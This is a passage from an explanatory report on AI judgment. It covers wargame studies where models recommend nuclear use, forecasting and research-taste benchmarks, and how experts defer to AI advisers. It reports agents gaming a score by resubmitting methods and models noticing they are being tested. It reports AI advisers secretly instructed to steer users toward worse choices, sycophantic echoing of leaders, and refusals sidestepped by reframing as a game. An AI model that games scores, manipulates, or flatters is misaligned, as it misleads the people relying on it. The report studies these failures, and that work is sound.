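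Three of the eight models made nuclear recommendations more often when researchers added two sentences, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and one raising a large nuclear strike as a possible response. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for DeepSeek-V3.2. No model became significantly more cautious. These effects are smaller than the one Payne found for deadlines, but their cause is clearer because the researchers changed only those two sentences.

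The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched on 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 percent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an office that asks once has a 20 percent chance of seeing that recommendation, and an office that asks five times has about a 67 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8^5). Some of this variation comes from running the models at temperature 1, and a lower temperature would probably reduce it. But a consistent model is not necessarily cautious, as the results for Gemini, the most consistent model in crises, show.

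Caution in one area also did not carry over to others. Nearly every response advised countries against acquiring nuclear weapons, but Gemini advised against cooperating on arms control 69 percent of the time. The arms control result may be partly due to the answer options, which were only to cooperate or refuse. When the researchers reran a small sample with "None of the above" as an extra option, models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control responses. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as a human adviser probably would have.

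### Advice that changes with the language

Changing the language of a question can have an even larger effect than adding a threat. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the role of strategic adviser to Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons whose rival has none. Nine rounds had already been played, and the model chose the action for the tenth and last. A nuclear launch would win the game, and the rival could not retaliate. The prompts were written in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, and did not mention civilians or morality. Each model answered 30 times per language in each of three situations, with Alpha losing, level or far ahead.

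When Alpha was far ahead and would win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it did so in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese ones. When Alpha was losing, language made little difference for Sonnet (97 and 90 percent), but Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 90 percent in English to 43 percent in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was far ahead, but it launched every time in French and Portuguese. Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in at most a third of runs in any situation or language, and never in Japanese. The other five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

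To test whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning was responsible, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. Moral costs and civilian deaths came up more often in the Japanese reasoning. A plausible but untested explanation is that they also come up more often in Japanese writing about nuclear weapons. Telling the model to reason in English had itself raised its launch rate from 40 percent to 93 percent, an effect as large as many of the differences between languages.

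No language reliably makes models more peaceful. In Payne's 2025 study, models chose to escalate the border dispute in none of 240 valid answers in English, but in 12 of 245 in French. In Touchent's game, French made Claude Sonnet more cautious when Alpha was far ahead. A foreign ministry could still easily check a model's advice by asking an important question in two languages and treating a reversal as a warning that the advice depends on something other than the facts.

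### From playing a state to advising a leader

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its record varies enormously with the set-up.

| Study | Situation | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of responses |
| Payne | Crisis without a deadline | Limited nuclear use or above in 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Limited nuclear use or above in 100% of games |
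| Touchent | Last move against a defenceless rival | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

The rows count different things, but their figures would still be far apart after any plausible conversion to a common measure. It would be a mistake to quote any one of them as the chance that GPT-5.2 would advise a president to use nuclear weapons.

Advising a leader also differs from playing a war game, because a player has to choose an action and wants to win, while a good adviser can ask for more information, describe how the rival might see things, or say that none of the options is good. Most of these experiments didn't allow for that. In two of them models gave recommendations, but only in a single exchange, and no study here gave a model's advice to a person who then had to decide. A leader might ignore a wild suggestion, or might be more easily persuaded by a moderate one that is wrong.

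Models may also recognise that they are in a test. In one answer to the mathematical version of the 2025 study, o3 seems to have identified the problem as an experiment on prospect theory. Recognising a test could make a model behave better than usual if it responds as though it is being evaluated, or worse if it responds as though nobody will get hurt. Touchent ran into a version of this problem when several models refused to answer a direct question about whether to launch a nuclear strike, so the study presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model that refuses to answer a minister's direct question might therefore choose to launch in an officer's simulation. The game format still has some practical relevance because military planners are starting to use language models in their own wargames.

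Above all, there is no agreed right answer to compare the models' choices with. Jensen and colleagues did not collect expert answers to their scenarios, partly because experts can disagree sharply. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than their models were. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove the people were right.

Restraint can be a mistake too. Suppose that a rival is massing troops, and that p is the chance it really means to attack. If the leader does nothing and the attack comes, the country suffers a loss L. If the leader threatens a rival that was only frightened, the threat starts a war that costs W. Assume, generously, that a threat always stops a real attacker and that doing nothing always calms a frightened one. Then a threat is the better choice only when

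p × L > (1 − p) × W

or when p is greater than W / (W + L). If the needless war would cost nine times as much as the attack, the leader should be more than 90 percent sure before making a threat. If the two would cost the same, 50 percent is enough. The same advice can therefore be wise or disastrous depending on the rival's intentions, and an escalation score counts only the threats.

GPT-5.2's defeats in the open-ended games illustrate the danger of too much restraint, since its opponents learned that they could attack it safely. But the rules rewarded attacking, so its losses don't show that a real country would have been wrong to hold back. A better test would vary the evidence an adviser gets about a rival's intentions and check whether its recommendations change too. The models in these studies changed their recommendations in response to deadlines, phrasing and language. This is evidence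 of poor judgment when the change has no bearing on the facts of the crisis, as with a translation into Japanese, but a real deadline does have some bearing on them.

### Which models researchers have tested

The newest models in these studies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, date from late 2025 and early 2026. None of the studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which may be more or less violent than the models tested. GPT-4 was far less violent than GPT-3.5 in the first experiments, but GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons against a defenceless opponent in nearly every run.

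None of the 2025 or 2026 studies includes Grok, the chatbot Trump reportedly consulted about Venezuela, or the versions of commercial models that armed forces have set up with their own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues warn that these customized versions may behave differently from the models they tested, and recommend evaluating each one separately.

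## How good is AI judgment on forecasts, strategy and AI safety?

Experts disagree about the right move in a nuclear crisis, so nobody could mark the models' choices in those wargames right or wrong. Some other kinds of judgment are easier to check. A forecast about next month can be checked next month, but a business strategy can only be judged roughly after some years, and an argument in philosophy may never be settled. As of late 2026, the best AI systems forecast short-term events about as well as expert forecasters. The evidence is less favourable for business strategy and for choosing between proposals for AI safety research.

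### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an adviser gives a 90 percent chance to a ceasefire that holds, 70 percent to a bill that fails and 20 percent to a strike that never comes. The score is

[(1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.2)²] / 3 = (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.18

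Nearly all of this score comes from the forecast about the bill, but the score is still better than the 0.25 an adviser would get by always saying 50 percent.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that this is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. If an event has a true chance p and the adviser states q, the expected score is

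p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The adviser can't change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. An adviser that states 90 percent for events that happen 60 percent of the time has an expected score of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50 percent. The Brier score is therefore a good way to expose confident errors, provided the outcomes become known.

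### AI systems against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). That gap is about the same as the gap between a forecaster who always gives the true probability and one who is off by 14 percentage points on every question (0.14² ≈ 0.02).

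By July 2026 the gap had probably closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. About half of the test's questions come from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May, which is not very surprising, since they can easily look up past rates. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events. On those, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

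"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would give the superforecasters a lead this large 41 percent of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 percent, so a small human lead over those systems remains plausible.

Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients and so has a stake in the answer, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, mostly from individuals working alone, and has since relied on a statistical extrapolation. Superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts, and teams do better than individuals. The institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn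 2026.

In a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, paid experts (Pros) answer the same new questions as AI systems (bots), which avoids the problem of an old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The Pros had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), with an implied margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could have been modestly better. Four of the ten Pros still outscored every individual bot. The large human lead that Good Judgment cited from Metaculus describes the contests of 2024 and 2025 better than those of 2026.

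Some sceptics have changed their minds. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that language models are now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they couldn't compete. On 20 August 2026, bots held first, fourth and fifth place in a Metaculus tournament open to people and AI. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so there are commercial interests on this side too.

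### From tournament questions to a leader's questions

The systems at the top of these rankings do more than an ordinary chatbot. Cassi's breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, estimates that good engineering of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the best of the bots that Metaculus ran with a single shared prompt finished 18th in the spring 2026 contest. A president who types a question into a chatbot will probably get a worse forecast than the leaderboards suggest.

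On ForecastBench's market questions, a system can also do well by copying the market price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found none that had reliably beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This weakens the claim that either the AI systems or the superforecasters showed independent judgment. Leaders also need answers to questions that have no market price to copy, such as whether a rival's cabinet is secretly divided.

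Good Judgment's best evidence for human judgment is a single forecast, which limits what it can show. In September 2025, superforecasters gave a 100 percent chance to a cut in US interest rates, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s and an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* was at times below 90. Rates were cut, but stating 100 percent instead of 92 improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is above 96 percent, and one cut can't show whether it was. Good Judgment also says that superforecasters have consistently forecast such decisions better than the market, which would be much stronger evidence if true.

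The time horizon matters even more. Good Judgment describes Metaculus's questions for bots as short-term by definition, and a system can enter ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after it submits forecasts. The invented prime minister received a forecast about the next eighteen months. In the measles outbreak tests described earlier, more capable models did better two weeks ahead but worse sixteen weeks ahead, so skill over a few weeks is a poor guide to skill over a year and a half.

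Frequent results also let developers correct their systems. Metaculus improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 by fitting a curve that converts stated probabilities into more accurate ones. That is about as much as models were improving on ForecastBench in a year. Many successful bots also limit how close their forecasts can get to 0 or 100 percent, because one misread question at very high confidence can erase a season's gains. Any office could copy this crude protection against confident errors, but fitting the curve requires hundreds of past forecasts with known outcomes.

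### Business strategy

Business strategy offers fewer such outcomes. For *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2026), Romasanta, Thomas and Levina made seven leading models choose a side in seven common dilemmas, and ran each model 50 times. The dilemmas were whether to explore new markets or exploit existing ones, centralise or decentralise, aim for short-term or long-term results, compete or collaborate, innovate radically or incrementally, sell a distinctive product or a cheap one, and use technology to replace workers or assist them.

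Almost every model preferred making a distinctive product, assisting workers and focusing on the long term. The models differed substantially only on whether to explore new opportunities or exploit existing ones, and ChatGPT favoured exploring. Romasanta and colleagues call such advice "trendslop" and attribute it to the popularity of these ideas in online business writing, where the success of low-cost companies such as Walmart and Costco gets less attention.

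The company's circumstances changed the answers surprisingly little. In more than 15,000 further trials, the researchers told ChatGPT that it was advising a technology start-up, a bank, a hospital group, a charity or some other organisation, with anything from a brief label to a detailed description. This raised or lowered the share of answers that followed the usual preference by 11 percent on average. Different prompts, such as asking for pros and cons or promising a reward, barely affected the preferences for distinctive products and assisted workers. On the other five dilemmas the answers moved by about 22 percent, mostly because of the order of the options.

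An invented example shows what this insensitivity could cost. Suppose that half of all companies should sell a distinctive product and half should compete on price. A model recommends distinctiveness to 95 percent of the first half. Suppose, generously, that the company's details always push the model in the right direction by 11 percentage points, so that it recommends distinctiveness to 84 percent of the second half. It is then right for

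0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 55.5 percent

of companies, only slightly better than a coin. Each company would still receive a memo that discussed its own industry and seemed to fit its case.

The study doesn't show that real advice is this bad, because nobody knows which option was right for the companies described. Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split between options as neutral, but it isn't necessarily correct. If most companies do better by planning for the long term, a good adviser would usually recommend it. They also report no comparison with human consultants, who read the same business press and may follow the same fashions. The effect of option order is more damaging, because no view of good strategy can justify it.

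When ChatGPT didn't have to choose between two options, it often recommended doing both. Romasanta and colleagues warn that a company that tries to offer both low prices and a distinctive product usually fails at both. A government that asks whether to race or negotiate could get a similar answer, although doing some of each may make more sense for a government than for a company.

### Choosing between research proposals

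The heads of AI companies face a related problem when they decide which safety research to fund. A promising proposal may take months to test, and its value may depend on AI systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise the proposals that experienced researchers prefer.

Baig and colleagues tested how often 19 AI models agreed with AI safety researchers about which of two proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Researchers who had not taken part in that person's discussion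 agreed with the preference an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time and the worst about 41 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

With 92 pairs, the margin of error for the best model is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.10

so its true rate could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. Even so, a gap of 17 points between the model and people is probably not just luck. It is harder to tell whether the model did better than a coin. If 19 models all guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them would score 60 percent.

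Models that were strong in other areas did not reliably show better judgment here. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, chance alone could produce the lowest score, about 41 percent, so it doesn't show that a model systematically prefers bad proposals.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, much like the effect of option order on business advice. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall score,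 it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. A developer could probably fix such a consistent mistake.

### Are experts' labels the right standard?

Before the discussions, two researchers' preferences matched only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent when Baig and colleagues counted only strongly confident judgments made after discussion, and to 77 percent when they also required the two-point gap. The benchmark therefore contains the easier cases, and the models failed on those. But the 53 percent figure means that a company that consulted one safety researcher for a few minutes might also have received advice little better than a coin flip.

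A critic in the online discussion of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals. A co-author agreed that it would be more precise to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another critic calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was long enough for either side to form a considered opinion.

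Could mistakes in the labels explain the models' low scores? Suppose that each pair has a truly better proposal, and that two experts each identify it with probability r and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.77

which gives r ≈ 0.87. A perfect model would then match the labels 87 percent of the time, and a model that matched them 60 percent of the time would be choosing the better proposal about 64 percent of the time. Random mistakes in the labels therefore hide only a little of the models' ability.

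Shared mistakes are a more serious concern, and no calculation from the labels can reveal them. If most safety researchers in 2026 overrate a fashionable method, a model with better judgment would lose points for disagreeing. Carrying out the proposals and seeing which worked would be a better standard, but that is expensive, and it may be impossible for work on future AI systems until those systems exist.

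Other benchmarks judge models against what happened later. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would attract citations and found them poor at it, but cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of quality. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The models often identified the problems that people went on to study, but seldom the concrete approaches. When experts rated the work without knowing who had written it, the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human work on expected success, and those whose ideas no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that the mismatch was not a sign of good original ideas.

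### Safety research with a measurable goal

AI does much better at safety research when it can test its ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy and answering confidently instead of admitting uncertainty, which is very close to confident error. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

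A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behavior that it closed. If a model gave honest answers 40 percent of the time and training raised this to 70 percent, the method closed half the gap. The agents improved on all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

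The agents could succeed without being especially good at predicting which ideas would work, because they could see from the scores which ones did. A proof checker gives the same advantage in mathematics. Their first choices were often conventional. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used variations on one existing approach. Making a score the goal can also lead to cheating. The agents cheated in 2.4 percent of attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck.

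Opus 4.8 and the newer Opus 5 both scored close to chance on TASTE. An AI company could therefore use agents that are excellent at reducing a measured fault but give little help in deciding which faults deserve attention. Chen and colleagues make the related point that their agents would have no score to improve for faults that nobody has yet learned to measure.

### Arguments without an agreed answer

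Some questions about the transition to advanced AI are partly philosophical, such as whether an AI system deserves moral consideration or what would make an agreement between AI systems fair. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if people can make progress on it by arguing, even though it has no accessible answer and no accepted method for finding one. They reason that experts who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about the quality of an argument. They therefore compare models' ratings of objections to a short text with experts' ratings.

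One text presents an argument meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection, that the first premise already contains an "ought", sounds clever but is wrong because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better objection is that the second premise introduces the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the first objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight. A leader who asked the model to find weaknesses in a policy paper could receive similarly fluent but mistaken criticism.

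Experts can agree closely even on a question of public policy. Four experts read an argument for letting voters approve as many candidates as they like, and rated the objection that voters would still have to think tactically. Their overall ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.35.

Those early tests used models from 2025 and before. Extra reasoning time made little difference to the models' scores. Cooper and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because training on mathematics and programming didn't carry over to conceptual questions. Later models improved. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines an enlarged version of the ratings test (60 percent of the total) with two other tests (20 percent each). One checks for consistency, for example whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than "A" alone. The other has 407 questions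 about agents that can predict one another's choices, a topic in decision theory (the study of how to choose well).

Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score in August 2026, at 73.6. A score of 100 is not realistic, because even a perfect judge would disagree with some of the experts' noisy ratings. Cooper and colleagues estimate that such a judge would score about 85 on the ratings test, which puts the ceiling for the whole index at

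0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Scores on the ratings test had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach its ceiling in about another year.

The decision theory questions have objectively correct answers, and Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent of them right. Guessing would give 40 percent, according to Epoch AI, which tracks the results. So even within philosophy, models have come closest to a perfect score on questions that can have an answer key. The ratings test depends heavily on one researcher, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all of the arguments. Other experts mostly agreed with her on the arguments they also rated, but a high score still largely means that a model thinks like a small group of colleagues. The consistency test doesn't depend on their judgment, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

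### Does judgment get worse as checking gets harder?

The results partly fit that idea. AI systems match experts on forecasts that can soon be checked and do well on research tasks that are scored, but they do poorly at choosing between research proposals. However, the tests differ in too many other ways to show that the difficulty of checking is the cause. The leading forecasting systems combine several models with extensive searches, while TASTE gave single models a short text to read. The business study had no human opponents. The steady improvement in conceptual reasoning also counts against the claim that models can't learn to judge questions that have no agreed answers.

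The tests also don't seem to measure one general ability. Opus 5 led the conceptual reasoning index but scored near chance on TASTE. Judging a written argument may be a different skill from judging whether a project will work, or TASTE's 92 pairs may be too few to reveal Opus 5's skill. Either way, an office can't assume that a model with a high score on one of these tests will give good advice on a different kind of decision.

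Some of the difference in engineering probably comes from how easily errors can be found. In one Metaculus tournament, 66 percent of the winning bot makers reviewed their bots' output by hand, which helped some of them catch errors in units or confusion about dates. They could do this because the questions had closed and they could see which forecasts were wrong. A company that builds an AI adviser on arms races would have few mistakes to study, and might not recognise the ones it had.

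## Can decision-makers catch bad advice?

Mistaken advice does little harm if the recipient can tell it is wrong. In experiments, people resisted most wrong answers from an AI system when they could check them by eye. But on judgment calls, even specialists usually adopted whatever the AI favoured, and few mentioned its influence afterwards. Several popular safeguards, including panels of AI models, are less effective than they seem.

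### Wrong answers that people can check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a danger because no alarm sounded. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it deserves more trust than their own judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

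*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on both failings with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

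People who knew least about AI changed their answer after about 20 percent of AI recommendations, compared with 25 percent for people with some knowledge and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. The percentages combine good and bad advice, so they measure how much people relied on AI but not how wisely. If the pattern holds in governments, the offices most exposed to bad advice may be those whose staff have just become comfortable with chatbots.

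Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer an estimated 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent. (The paper's headline figures, 3.9 and 9 percent, are lower because they also count rounds in which the AI was right.)

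Kahn and colleagues tentatively credit military training. Knowledge of AI did not predict which individuals made these errors, so it doesn't seem to be the reason. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 percent for the public. The analysis adjusted for this gap, but people who choose an army career may differ in other ways.

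The paper probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than trust, but the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected the advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, which is close to the paper's total of 516.

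### Judgment calls

A randomised trial at Anthropic used a task much closer to a policy decision. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand it or end it (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*). The specialists worked with a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

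A secret coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it was told not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Across the four analytical choices, the specialists took the agent's option, which was set by a coin flip, 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. If the choices were independent, about 55 percent of the specialists took the agent's option on all four (0.86^4). The flip for the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier flips alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with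 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. A leader who examines only the final recommendation may therefore miss the choices that produced it.

More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A prime minister who says he uses chatbots only for a second opinion may likewise be understating their influence on him.

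The trial shows that participants deferred to the agent, but not that they made a mistake, because both options were defensible. People with no strong view might have gone along with a human colleague just as readily. The trial was also small, and KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but the main result is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

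The agent also had substantial benefits. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The agent reduced errors that a reviewer can find, but it also largely determined the choices that a reviewer can't mark right or wrong.

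Expertise seems to help with the first kind. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an AI agent on a data science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to check the agent's work. In the Anthropic trial, by contrast, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence.

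Feeling helped doesn't show that the advice was good, either. In an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people rated options in everyday decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker, before and after consulting an AI. Some of the AI advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers multiplied the odds that a participant would prefer that option by roughly five to eight, yet 76 to 87 percent of participants called them helpful. An honest but mistaken adviser wouldn't deliberately promote a worse option, but its user would have the same trouble noticing that the advice was bad.

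### What is different about leaders

None of these participants was a minister or general. Leaders have some advantages over them, such as large staffs, several sources of information and long experience of advisers with agendas, but leaders also work under conditions that make bad advice harder to catch.

*What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, a November 2026 essay in TIME by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, warns that AI can repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them as if they were authoritative analysis. The study of flattering chatbots makes this plausible, since models endorsed their users far more often than people did. A president who suspects that a rival is preparing to attack, and words a question to the AI in a way that reflects this suspicion, may mistake the answer for independent confirmation.

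Subordinates could point this out, but they may hesitate to contradict a superior who has already been impressed by the machine. Suppose that each of five advisers has a 30 percent chance of noticing a flaw, independently of the others. If an adviser who notices it speaks up 90 percent of the time, the chance that the leader hears about it is

1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.9)^5 ≈ 79 percent

If advisers speak up only 20 percent of the time, it falls to 27 percent, although they are just as perceptive.

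Some leaders hear the objection and look elsewhere for an answer they prefer. Engelland's *AI as executive advisor* describes how the chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean games company, wanted to avoid a $250 million payout to one of its studios. His head of corporate development warned that firing the studio's founders would not cancel the payment and would invite a lawsuit. The chief executive then asked ChatGPT, received a detailed takeover plan and carried it out. A Delaware court ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio head and noted that executives must use independent human judgment. The head of corporate development had given a correct warning in time but had no power to stop the plan.

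Leaders often have little time to check the advice they get. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that, during the war with Iran, the Maven system brought information to senior American commanders in minutes, when it used to take hours or days. Leaders could use the time saved to check the output, but in a crisis they're more likely to act sooner.

Leaders also learn the results of their decisions late. Participants in the aircraft experiments learned immediately whether their practice answers were right, and those who did well were generally less likely to change their answers later. A head of government can't practise on crises and get immediate feedback. Leaders can see how the adviser performs on routine questions, but a good record there can make them careless. Kahn and colleagues note that, in earlier research, people made significantly more automation bias errors with systems that were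 always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied.

### How many advisers is a panel of models worth?

An obvious precaution is to ask several models. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who studies AI governance, recommends something close to this in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), her published answers to a journalist's questions about President Lee's use of Gemini. When she can't easily get what she wants from one model, she tries several independent ones, preferably from different countries, as she would ask people from several academic fields about a hard problem. The value of this depends on how independent the models are.

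Suppose that n advisers estimate the same quantity. Each adviser's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two advisers have correlation r. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m fully independent advisers it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent advisers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five models with r = 0.6 count as about 1.5 advisers (5 / 3.4). As n grows, m approaches 1 / r, so even a thousand such models would count as fewer than 1.7. The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates but only a rough guide to votes on what to do.

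Measured correlations between models' errors are somewhat lower than 0.6, but still high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent advisers. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1 percent of test items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item in the whole test.

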